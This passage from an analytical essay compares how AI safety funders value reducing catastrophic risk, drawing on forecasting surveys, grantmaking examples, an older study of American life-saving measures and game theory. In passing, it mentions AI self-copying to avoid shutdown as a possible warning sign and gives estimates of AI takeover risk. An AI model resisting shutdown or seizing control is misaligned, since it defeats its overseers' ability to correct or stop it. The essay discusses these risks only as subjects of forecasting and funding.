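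Legal limits and policies would complicate all these tests. Anthropic has said that its fund will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, so a lack of such grants would show that the fund had followed this policy. The policy also stops the fund from lobbying on the company's behalf. Employees can support political campaigns with their own money, but a database of charitable grants may not include those gifts.

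## What the differences between funders show

A stake in AI companies is only one reason why two funders might offer different amounts for the same project, and outsiders usually see only the amounts. The funders may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much the project would help, or how much the future is worth. Or they may agree on all of this, but a law or a lack of staff limits what one of them can offer.

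Funders A and B are considering the same research project, and neither publishes its reasoning:

| | Funder A | Funder B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Share of that risk the project would remove | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Expected reduction | 0.3 basis points | 0.01 basis points | 30 |
| Highest price per basis point | $200 million | $100 million | 2 |
| Most it would pay for the project | $60 million | $1 million | 60 |

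An outsider who expects the project to remove 0.1 basis points would conclude that A will pay $600 million per basis point and B only $10 million. By the funders' own estimates, the most they would pay per basis point differs by a factor of 2. If A and B agreed about the total risk, the most they would pay for the project would differ by a factor of 6 instead of 60. If they also agreed about the project, it would differ by a factor of 2.

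Equal grants are weak evidence that funders have the same beliefs, since disagreements can also cancel out. A funder with a lower estimate of the risk may have a higher estimate of the project's effect.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds that AI will kill off humanity, so researchers collect people's judgements. Jones used a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher figures. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, probably because worried people are more likely to attend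 such events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which the career calculator cited, compared forecasts from 89 experts in various fields with those of 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. In the results reported by Hadshar and the Institute, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, it was closer to six times as high.

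A smaller project in 2023 brought together people who disagreed much more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, debated 11 worried experts for eight weeks. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff helped find the worried experts. The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

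The institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. In the May and June 2026 round, forecasters considered both slow progress, which would leave AI still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, which would have it match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The last round in the table below comes from a separate survey of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit for existential risk leaders.

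| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
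| Sceptics in the debate | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts in the debate | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power before 2100 | 25% |

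The worried group's final median estimate of the risk in the debate was 167 times the sceptics'. If the two groups agreed about everything else, a grant that costs $100 million per basis point of risk reduction on the worried group's estimate would cost about $17 billion per basis point on the sceptics'. That is about five times what it would cost to save the same expected number of people alive today with bed nets.

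Much of this disagreement is about timing. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A sceptic might therefore agree with the worried group that the total risk is high, and disagree only about whether research today can affect a danger four centuries away.

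The newer panel's forecasts also depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. For catastrophe by 2030, the estimate was more than twelve times as high (1% compared with 0.08%). The typical expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress was rapid, and about 30% if it was slow. Superforecasters sometimes gave higher estimates than the experts. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

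Past accuracy doesn't show whose estimate of the risk a funder should use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The gap between the estimates of people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it is also unlikely to close soon. When the two groups debated, the sceptics typically put in 80 hours and the worried group 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They looked for events by 2030 that might change their minds, such as a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found should close only about 5% of the gap.

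Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people's worry about AI depends strongly on how much they expect it to speed up science and industry. Forecasts of AI's effect on yearly economic growth run from an extra 0.3 percentage points to more than 1,000%. According to Cotra, sceptics think their opponents are wrong because people always expect too much of new technology, while their opponents think sceptics assume there will be obstacles without examining them.

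Estimates from people who direct grants are much closer together. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, put the risk at 70% in 2025. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Dario Amodei, one of the Anthropic co-founders who have pledged most of their shares, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things would go very badly. These estimates differ by less than a factor of three, although the three men were not all answering the same question. The middle half of the summit attendees' answers ranged from 14% to 50%, a difference of less than a factor of four.

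Sceptics probably seldom become AI safety grantmakers, so the gap of 167 is more useful for explaining why most foundations give nothing to the field than for explaining differences among those that give. There is also a limit to how much risk estimates can explain among the funders who do give, because no risk can exceed 100%. If two funders both put the risk above 10%, their estimates are within a factor of ten of each other.

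The effect on price may be smaller still, because someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain probably also thinks it is hard to prevent. As an illustration, take a $100 million project that reduces the odds of catastrophe by one part in a thousand. "Odds" here means the probability that catastrophe happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

| Initial risk | Reduction | Price per basis point |
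|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 basis points | $1 billion |
| 10% | 0.9 basis points | $111 million |
| 50% | 2.5 basis points | $40 million |
| 90% | 0.9 basis points | $111 million |
| 99% | 0.1 basis points | $1 billion |

Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover, if powerful AI arrived soon, below 10% or above 90%. Between 10% and 90%, the price in this example varies by less than a factor of three. It would vary by a factor of nine with the formula used for A and B, where the project removes a fixed share of the risk.

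### Research or advocacy

Funders who agree about the risk can still disagree about what would reduce it. Geoffrey Irving thinks AI companies' plans for alignment might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. As *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* explains, people can usually judge and correct a model's work while the model is less intelligent than they are. Once models are more intelligent than people, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. If Irving is right, research on neglected ideas before then could be very valuable.

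*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that additional effort now does more good through advocacy than through research. It estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover", and in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. These numbers show that few people are making the case for AI safety to governments, but they are weaker evidence that governments would act if more people did.

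If doubling either group reduced risk by the same amount, an extra advocate would reduce risk about 3.6 times as much as an extra researcher, because there are fewer advocates. The two would be equally valuable only if doubling the number of researchers reduced risk about 3.6 times as much as doubling the number of advocates.

The disagreement can be much larger if success requires both research and advocacy. One funder might think there is a 50% chance that researchers will find a reliable method of alignment in time, but only a 5% chance that governments will make companies use it. For that funder, raising the chance of government action by one percentage point adds half a point to the chance of success, ten times as much as raising the chance of finding a method by one point. A funder who swapped the two probabilities would favour research by the same margin. Both would put the chance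 of success at 2.5%, but they would disagree a hundredfold about how valuable research is compared with advocacy.

Such disagreements can make the gap arbitrarily large. A funder who thinks a project will achieve nothing, or will do harm (as Karnofsky fears much policy work will), has no reason to fund it at any price.

Advocates also suspect that grantmakers' backgrounds distort their judgement. The head of an advocacy group that the major funders had declined to support examined the AI safety teams at five of them (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund) and found nearly four people with a background in academic research for every expert in political advocacy. Former researchers may find research easier to assess and more comfortable to fund, and they may know the applicants. The teams sometimes consult political experts,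 but these consultations are informal and often at a junior level, so they may not correct the bias.

Cotra's account of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants from 2015 to 2022 gives this some support. Cotra said most decisions came down to rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety". A team used to choosing grants this way could easily have trouble recognising a good lobbyist. But these grants were for technical research, so it was natural for the team to look for researchers.

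A bias of this kind may have only a small effect. Suppose a team has four former researchers and one former advocate, each of whom rates projects in their own field at twice their true value and judges the other field accurately. The team's average ratings would be 1.8 times the true value for research and 1.2 times for advocacy. That gives research an unfair advantage of 50%, which is much smaller than the hundredfold disagreement above.

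People in the field don't all favour research, either. The summit attendees could each choose up to three areas they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14, behind advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. One critic replied that the organisers had invited people with similar views and encouraged them to read similar essays beforehand. Attendees may also have thought technical research was valuable but already growing fast enough.

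### Which catastrophes count, and for how long

Some differences in values change how much it costs a funder to reduce risk by a basis point, such as whether the funder counts only extinction. Christiano put the chance that humanity would ruin its future at 50%, but the chances of extinction and of an AI takeover at only about 20% each. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. If he is right, preventing takeovers costs about four times as much per basis point for a funder who cares only about extinction as for one who counts every takeover.

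The summit attendees disagreed about this too. One did not count a future without human control as disempowerment if human values still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose power, though they thought the future might not be bad if it did. Funders with such disagreements can accept the same forecast of what AI will do but calculate different prices.

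Other values affect only how much a funder is willing to pay. Counting future people makes removing a basis point of risk worth more, without changing how many basis points a grant removes. Published estimates of the lives that extinction would destroy range from 8 billion, the number of people alive today, to about 5 × 10⁵⁵. A lower discount rate also makes removing a basis point worth more, as in Sempere's 2021 formula.

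The value of the future also depends on how long the danger lasts, as Thorstad has argued. In Thorstad's simplest model, each century that humanity survives is equally valuable, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it will last an average of 1 ÷ r centuries, including this one. If the risk is 20%, preventing extinction this century therefore gains only five centuries on average, because humanity would probably go extinct within the next few centuries anyway.

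The gain is much larger if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that leads to a safe one:

| Risk in each century | Centuries gained by surviving this one |
|---|---|
| 20% forever | 5 |
| 20% now, 10% from next century | 10 |
| 20% now, 1% from next century | 100 |
| 20% now, 0.1% from next century | 1,000 |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 19 |

A funder who would pay $1 billion to remove a basis point of this century's risk in the first case should be willing to pay $200 billion in the fourth. The higher price is justified only if the danger falls very far and very soon. If the danger lasts for 20 centuries, humanity will probably not survive to reach the safe period.

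If the danger is permanent, two funders who disagree about the level of risk should still be willing to pay the same amount for a grant, as long as they expect it to remove the same share of this century's risk. Suppose one funder puts the risk at 20% in every century and the other puts it at 2%. The more pessimistic funder expects the grant to remove ten times as many basis points, so it calculates a tenth of the price per basis point. But it also values each basis point a tenth as much, because it expects surviving this century to gain 5 centuries instead of 50, so the two effects cancel exactly.

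If both funders expect a time of perils followed by the same safe future, the effects don't cancel, and the pessimist should pay ten times as much as the optimist. Some people who work on AI expect a future like this because a well-aligned superintelligence might help guard against later dangers. Nobody can measure how low the later risk would be.

Large differences in willingness to pay may not affect the prices funders accept. Two foundations with equal budgets that give only to AI safety could value a basis point of risk reduction at $10 billion and $10 trillion and still choose the same grants, if both run out of money before they run out of good projects. The difference matters more when a foundation divides its money among causes. A funder who counts only present people may stop giving to AI safety once bed nets become the better buy, at a point where a funder who also counts distant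 generations will continue.

### Law, reputation and staff

Two donors can also pay different prices without disagreeing about anything. In the United States, a donor can deduct gifts to charities from taxable income, but not gifts to political groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, according to a reader's comment in Transformer. If a donor saves 40 cents in tax for each dollar given to charity, a $1 million gift to a research charity costs $600,000, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) group costs $1 million. If each gift would remove 0.01 basis points of risk, the donor pays $60 million per basis point for research and $100 million for political work. A foundation whose money is already set aside for charity gets no deduction when it makes a grant, so it may compare the same two projects differently.

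Reputation can matter more to a large funder than to a small one. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy had to be more cautious than many of its grantees, because helpful projects throughout the field would struggle to find money if it failed. A $2 million grant might, for example, have a 0.2% chance of causing a scandal that would make $1 billion of the funder's other grants a tenth less effective. The expected loss is equivalent to $200,000 of grants, which raises the price by 10%. With a 5% chance, the expected loss would be $5 million, and the price would be 3.5 times as high as with no risk of scandal. A donor who gives away only $2 million a year could ignore almost all of this expected loss.

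Staff time can affect which projects a funder considers. In 2024, Cotra's call for proposals for tests of AI agents, which had unusually detailed requirements, led to $25 million in grants. Cotra acknowledged that a critic could say the same effort might have funded twice as much work across ten areas. Whether the narrower approach was better depends on how much the extra care improved the projects. Two grantmakers with identical views about AI could reasonably disagree about that and make very different grants.

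Todd estimated that some groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher, and Coefficient claimed that outside donors could do two to five times as much good per dollar. These figures suggest how large the effects of restrictions are, though they also partly reflect differences in budgets. Restrictions could still plausibly explain the whole twofold difference between A's and B's highest prices.

### Telling the explanations apart

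A researcher could learn a lot by giving several funders the same proposals. Each funder would state its estimate of the total risk, how much each project would reduce it, the most it would pay per basis point and how much it would actually give. Different causes would leave different patterns:

| Pattern in the answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A expects ten times as much risk reduction as B from every project | Total risk |
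| A expects more from research and B expects more from advocacy | Tractability |
| Their estimates agree, but A would pay more per basis point for every project | Values or budget |
| Their estimates and highest prices agree, but B refuses certain groups | Law or reputation |
| Their estimates and highest prices agree, but B passes over good small projects | Staff time |

The researcher could separate the effect of a funder's values from the effect of its budget by asking each funder what it would do with twice as much money. A funder that had been short of money would accept more expensive projects. One that was already paying as much as it thought a basis point of risk reduction was worth would save the money or give it to another cause.

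The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has part of this evidence. Its recommenders consider the same applicants and direct the same donor's money, so legal limits and the donor's reputation can't easily explain their differences. Yet they disagreed sharply about MIRI in 2025, so differences in beliefs or values alone can evidently cause large disagreements. But each recommender's curve combines risk, tractability and values into a single number, so even the full set of curves wouldn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

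Coefficient Giving provides the opposite comparison, because the same staff assess projects for both Good Ventures and outside donors. The price gap between these donors must therefore come from differences in their budgets, their preferences, or what they can fund.

The UK's Alignment Project created another opportunity to compare funders. Irving wrote that the AI Security Institute had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 very promising ones, but was £13 million to £17 million short of what it needed to fund them. The institute invited other funders to help. They could rely on its reviews, so a shortage of staff would have mattered less than usual. If the institute recorded which proposals each funder wanted or turned down, those records could show whether funders judge the same research differently.

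The summit survey asked the same people about their beliefs about risk and their views on spending. Those who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Some disagreement about where to spend money may therefore come from different expectations about timing. Prices could also have been calculated if the survey had asked how much risk an extra $10 million would remove.

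Records of rejected grants would also help. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy originally planned to publish the grants it rejected and explain why. It dropped the plan even before AI policy became so contentious, and it now has critics who might use such records to embarrass it.

Some funders may never have estimated a price, even privately. After FTX collapsed, Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks and had no time to examine any of them deeply. If she gave a price per basis point of risk reduction now, it would be a new estimate rather than the reason for her original decisions. The advocate who counted grantmakers' backgrounds wants funders to write down their criteria before they choose grants, as some public funding schemes do. One scheme for homelessness services gave a programme up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. A similar list for AI safety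 would show how much weight a funder gave to political skill and to research experience, but not how much the funder would pay for a basis point.

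## Whether funders should try to converge

Suppose funder A pays $300 million to remove a basis point of risk and funder B pays $100 million. A's last $300 million removes one basis point. Spent on projects like B's, it would remove three, a net gain of two basis points at no extra cost. The argument for equal prices is that funders should keep moving money in this way until no gap remains. It has five premises:

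1. Both prices measure the same thing.
2. Both prices are correct.
3. B's projects can absorb the extra money without becoming more expensive.
4. Somebody is able to move the money.
5. The move gives up nothing else of value.

Different definitions could account for most of the gap. If A counts only extinction, extinction makes up 40% of existential risk, and A's projects reduce every part of the risk in the same proportion, then A is paying $120 million per basis point of existential risk reduction. Moving the $300 million would then give up 2.5 basis points of reduction to gain three.

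B's projects would also become more expensive as money arrived, because B has presumably funded the best ones already. A's remaining projects would become cheaper on average, because A would drop the worst first. Suppose that each $1 million moved raises B's marginal price by $1 million per basis point and lowers A's by the same amount. Moving x million dollars then removes an additional

ln[(100 + x) × (300 − x) ÷ 30,000] basis points.

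The gain is largest when x is 100. Both funders then pay $200 million per basis point at the margin, and moving the money has reduced risk by 0.29 basis points. If prices had stayed constant, the same $100 million would have reduced it by 0.67. When x is 200, the two prices have swapped and the gain is zero. Funders who knew the price gap but not how quickly it would close could easily move too much money.

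### A test on American safety measures

Researchers at Harvard tried this kind of calculation on life-saving measures in the United States. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures and adjusted them to a common definition, the net cost per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

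Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who supervised the research, then asked what the country could gain by moving money between the measures. They had national figures for 185 measures, and asked experts how much of the target population each reached. According to a report that Tengs wrote for the NCPA, an American think tank, these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money in the best way would have saved 1,230,000 years of life. The average cost would have fallen from about $36,000 to $17,400 per year of life saved.

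Tengs and Graham estimated the gain at 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before and kept $31.1 billion. This could exceed what it was spending because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost.

One of Tengs's examples compares screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, which cost $236 per year of life saved, with controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which cost $5.4 million. Screening reached 80% of the babies. Another $45,000 a year would have reached the rest and saved 192 more years of life, while the same sum spent on controlling emissions saved about three days. But the screening programme could not have used more than that extra $45,000, because it would have paid for screening every baby.

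Cheap measures ran out quickly in a larger example too. Tengs took ten measures that together cost $210 million a year and funded them in order of cost-effectiveness. This saved 9,325 years of life instead of 7,645, an improvement of 22%. Most of the money still went to heart transplants, because the cheaper measures used so little of it. Funding the measures that affected the most people saved almost as many years, 8,999.

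The law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that much of the money Tengs and Graham wanted to move was not being spent. Of the 185 measures in their study, 90 were environmental controls, and the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11 of those. Tengs said the study assumed no implementation for just 20 of the 185, so it must have treated at least 59 of the other 79 environmental controls as partly or fully in force when no agency required them. One was a ban on asbestos products that a court had overturned.

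Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some companies might have adopted the controls without being told to. Heinzerling found this implausible for controls that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved and mostly benefit people outside the company. If companies weren't paying for the controls, nobody could redirect the money to screening babies.

Some measures also appeared more than once, with estimates from different analysts. Suppose one analyst estimates that a measure costs $1 million per year of life saved and another estimates $10 million for the same measure. Moving $10 million from the second entry to the first would appear to save nine more years of life, even though the money would still fund the same measure. A list of AI safety grants could easily contain the same error, since the microdooms model and the career calculator give very different prices for similar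 careers.

Heinzerling's other criticisms were that the toxin controls came almost entirely from two defunct programmes, that the study counted only lives saved as a benefit, and that it relied on contestable moral judgements about whose lives to save. These criticisms weaken the estimate of 60,200 lives but don't show that the gain was zero. By Heinzerling's own account, over half of the gain came from medical measures and only about 5% from controlling toxins, though some of the money for the medical measures may have come from controls that nobody was paying for.

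Even real spending would have been hard to move, because the study counted costs to companies, patients and governments, and no official could transfer a factory's spending on filters to a hospital. AI safety money is easier to redirect, but it still belongs to separate donors. The American researchers could also count deaths, whereas in AI safety the price of reducing risk through any project depends on somebody's beliefs about a catastrophe that has not happened.

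### When funders disagree about the prices

Suppose funder A thinks research costs $100 million per basis point of risk reduction and advocacy costs $300 million, while funder B thinks the reverse. A funds research and B funds advocacy, so each thinks it pays $100 million per basis point while the other pays $300 million. A would like B to move its money to research, but B thinks every $300 million moved would reduce risk by two fewer basis points.

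An outsider who trusts both funders equally would expect $300 million to remove two basis points in either use, and would see no reason to move money between them. If the outsider thought A three times as likely as the other funder to be right, research would cost $120 million per basis point and advocacy $200 million, and moving money to research would seem worthwhile. The funders therefore have no common price to equalise until they agree on whose beliefs to use.

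Each funder can still equalise prices across its own grants. Suppose a funder estimates that its last research grant cost $100 million per basis point of risk reduced, and its last policy grant cost $300 million. It is wasting money, whatever anyone else believes, unless it cannot easily move the money, for example because it has no staff to find more research projects.

Perhaps funders shouldn't disagree so much. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" if they start with the same probabilities, update them correctly on whatever evidence they see, and have common knowledge of each other's resulting estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Under these conditions the two estimates must be equal, even if the people never show each other their evidence.

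For example, two grantmakers each think a new alignment method has a 50% chance of working. One runs a pilot study and gets a result that would be four times as likely if the method worked, so it raises its estimate to 80%. The other tests the method separately, gets a result that would be twice as likely if the method didn't work, and lowers its estimate to 33%. When they exchange estimates, each can infer how strong the other's evidence was. The combined odds are 4 × ½, or two to one in favour, so both should now estimate 67%. This is higher than the average of their estimates, about 57%, because the favourable evidence was stronger.

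AI safety funders don't meet these conditions. They rarely publish their estimates, and a grant shows only a bound on what a funder would pay. They may also start with very different ideas about how technology develops. The sceptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate still disagreed widely after eight weeks. Aumann's theorem implies that they started with different probabilities, failed to update correctly, or did not fully trust each other to be honest and rational. The theorem doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

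A simpler approach is to average the estimates. Suppose that a grant would really remove four basis points of risk, and two funders estimate two and eight. Their average is five. The squared errors of the two estimates are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10, while the squared error of the average is only 1. In general,

squared error of the average = mean squared error − variance of the estimates.

The variance here is 9. Variance can't be negative, so by this measure the average is at least as good as a typical estimate. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If the grant would really remove only half a basis point, the average is ten times too high.

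Funders would also have to agree on what to average. Suppose that a $100 million grant removes one basis point according to A and a hundredth of one according to B:

| What the funders average | Result | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| The two reductions | 0.505 basis points | $198 million |
| The logarithms of the two reductions | 0.1 basis points | $1 billion |
| The two prices | | $5.05 billion |

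A funder who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right, and wants the largest expected reduction, should average their estimates of the reduction. But B's estimate then has little effect on the price. Even if B thought the grant would achieve nothing, the price would only double, from A's $100 million to $200 million. A sceptical funder might reasonably refuse to pool estimates this way, because the result is nearly always close to the optimist's.

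### What independence is worth

Disagreement among funders can be useful because it gives a good project more than one chance. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 40% of good projects. If their mistakes are unrelated, a good project is rejected by both of two funders 16% of the time, and by all of three funders 6.4% of the time. If all three follow the same adviser, they all reject it 40% of the time.

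As AI models became more capable, experiments on them could teach researchers more about safety, so money for technical research should have achieved more. Coefficient Giving admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to act on this view and was "playing catch-up". The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting some of this research with money that Coefficient didn't control. If that fund had followed Coefficient's priorities, its grantees would probably have had to wait.

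Manifund estimates that the fund gave about $15 million in 2025, under 4% of Coefficient's total, and lists it as having one full-time employee. The fund was too small to make up for Coefficient's delay, but its early money may have kept researchers in the field until Coefficient was ready to support them.

One success is limited evidence for independence. Coefficient mentioned the episode while asking for more funders, and a story about an independent fund wasting its money would have been less useful. But the loss from waste is usually small. If a $15 million fund achieves nothing with its money, the field loses what that money could have bought elsewhere, which is 0.075 basis points of risk reduction at $200 million per basis point.

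Independence is more dangerous when a project could raise the risk, because the funder who pays for it is likely to be the one whose estimate is most wrong. Suppose a project would add 0.1 basis points of risk, and each funder's estimate of its effect has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 basis points. A single funder has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a beneficial one. If any of five funders could pay for the whole project, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

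Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. They proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should lean towards what the group would decide, for example by pooling judgements before anyone acts. If the five funders in the example averaged their estimates and followed the result, they would fund the harmful project only 1.3% of the time.

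Giving every funder a veto would be a worse solution than averaging their estimates. If the project would instead lower the risk by 0.1 basis points, each funder has an 84% chance of recognising that it lowers the risk, but the chance that all five do is only 42%. If they used their average estimate, they would approve the project 99% of the time.

This suggests that funders should compare judgements before supporting a project that might do serious harm, and otherwise act independently. A failed study of how models work will usually just waste money. A clumsy political campaign could turn officials against AI safety for years, and some research could help companies build dangerous models sooner. But funders disagree about which projects might do serious harm. Holden Karnofsky, who has doubts about policy work, would want much more consultation than a funder who sees advocacy as the main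 bottleneck.

### Beliefs, bars and grants

Funders can converge on their beliefs, their funding bars or the grants they make, and converging on one doesn't guarantee converging on the others. Two funders with the same bar will still make different grants if they disagree about how much a project reduces risk.

Funders can also support the same group for different reasons, or hold all the same beliefs and still make different grants. Lightcone says that every institution that used to fund it still considers it highly cost-effective. Many have stopped or cut their support because of what it calls "political or institutional constraints". Lightcone was asking for donations when it made this claim, so it may have been biased in its own favor. If the claim is accurate, persuading those funders that Lightcone is valuable would not change their grants, because they already agree.

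Equal bars reduce risk most reliably when funders also hold the same beliefs. Coefficient and GiveWell could bring their bars for global health closer together because they estimate benefits in similar ways. But two funders with different beliefs could adopt the same nominal bar without narrowing the gap in what they actually pay to reduce risk.

If funders share beliefs, they can close a gap between their bars without giving each other money. Suppose B has run out of money after funding everything cheaper than $100 million per basis point, and has rejected $10 million worth of projects that cost $120 million per basis point. A is still making grants at $300 million per basis point. If A funds B's rejected projects instead of its own last $10 million of grants, it removes 0.083 basis points of risk rather than 0.033. B only needs to share its files, provided the applicants agree.

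Sharing assessments also saves staff time. The AI Security Institute assessed more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, so the project's partners could support good research without reading them all. But the partners also share the institute's mistakes. If its reviewers overlook a good project, the other partners probably won't find it among the applications.

Funders could keep some independence by sharing facts about a project but not their ratings of it. The project's budget, its other sources of money and the results of its last grant are the same for every funder, so collecting them once saves work. If grantmakers write down their own ratings before seeing anyone else's, they can still compare them later without having copied one another.

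### Publishing a bar

A public bar would let outsiders work out what a funder should support. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) quotes an example from outside AI. Balsa campaigns against the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports. Dylan Matthews, who works at Coefficient, applied Coefficient's 1,000x bar for global health and wellbeing to repealing the Act. He concluded that the bar implied spending $1.7 million for a 1% chance of bringing repeal forward by ten years.

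Balsa is trying to raise $650,000 for the next year. By Matthews's figure, that would be worth giving if it raised the chance of early repeal by about 0.38 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, but Balsa and a critic can now argue about the same number. If one estimates 0.1 points and the other estimates 1, they know that their disagreement affects whether Balsa is worth funding.

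An AI funder that published a bar of $100 million per basis point would give applicants a similar target. A $2 million project would have to remove 0.02 basis points of risk. Other funders could also see whether their own bar was higher or lower, and whether they should look through that funder's rejections.

The bar would be easier to abuse than the one for health, because plausible-looking assumptions in AI safety can produce almost any result, and an applicant who knows the bar can choose assumptions that just reach it. The bar would also have to change with the funder's budget and the supply of projects, as the Long-Term Future Fund's did. A funder could reduce the temptation to tailor assumptions by publishing its own estimates for a few past grants alongside the bar, so that applicants and critics could see how optimistic its assumptions usually are.

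### Waiting for someone else to pay

Even funders who agree that a project is good have a reason to let others pay for it. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for coordinating donors, contrasts this with ordinary investment, where investors want to be early because the first money buys the largest share of a company. Donors get no shares, so each would rather be last and, if others pay for the project, spend the money on something that nobody else will support.

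Suppose that a project costs $1 million, and A and B each value it as much as $1.5 million of their own other grants. They decide separately whether to offer the money:

| | B offers | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A offers | Each gains $1 million | A gains $0.5 million, B gains $1.5 million |
| A waits | A gains $1.5 million, B gains $0.5 million | Neither gains anything |

Funder A should wait if it is sure that funder B will pay, and pay if it is sure that B won't. When neither can tell what the other will do, the stable outcome is for each to offer half the time. The project then gets nothing a quarter of the time, even though either funder would have paid for it alone.

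In practice, the funders would probably reconsider the project after a few months. Its funding would then be delayed rather than lost, but its founders may take other jobs in the meantime. Waiting also makes the funding record misleading, because an outsider who sees A decline the project could conclude that it costs more than A is willing to pay, when A expected B to fund it.

Funders are tempted to wait for each other to pay because their beliefs and values differ. If A and B had the same beliefs and values, A would not care which of them kept the leftover $1 million, because B would spend it the same way. Neither would then gain by making the other pay. Converging on beliefs and values would therefore remove the temptation to wait, but donors who will never agree need another way to split the cost.

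Conditional promises are one way to discourage donors from waiting for others to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, offers matching pledges that pay out only when other donors give, at rates such as 50 cents, $1 or $3 for each outside dollar. The fund intends them to encourage other donors and make its grantees less dependent on it. Donors also have less reason to wait, because a group may lose the matching money if they hold back. This works only if they believe the fund would withhold the money from a good group.

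### Trades between donors

Donors with different beliefs or values can also gain by agreeing to change their grants together. The philosopher Toby Ord calls bargains between people with different values moral trades. Suppose that A and B each have $1 million. The table shows how much each values spending $1 million on three kinds of work, in points that are meaningful only to that donor:

| Work | Value to A | Value to B |
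|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | 2 |
| Advocacy | 2 | 10 |
| Securing AI models against theft | 8 | 8 |

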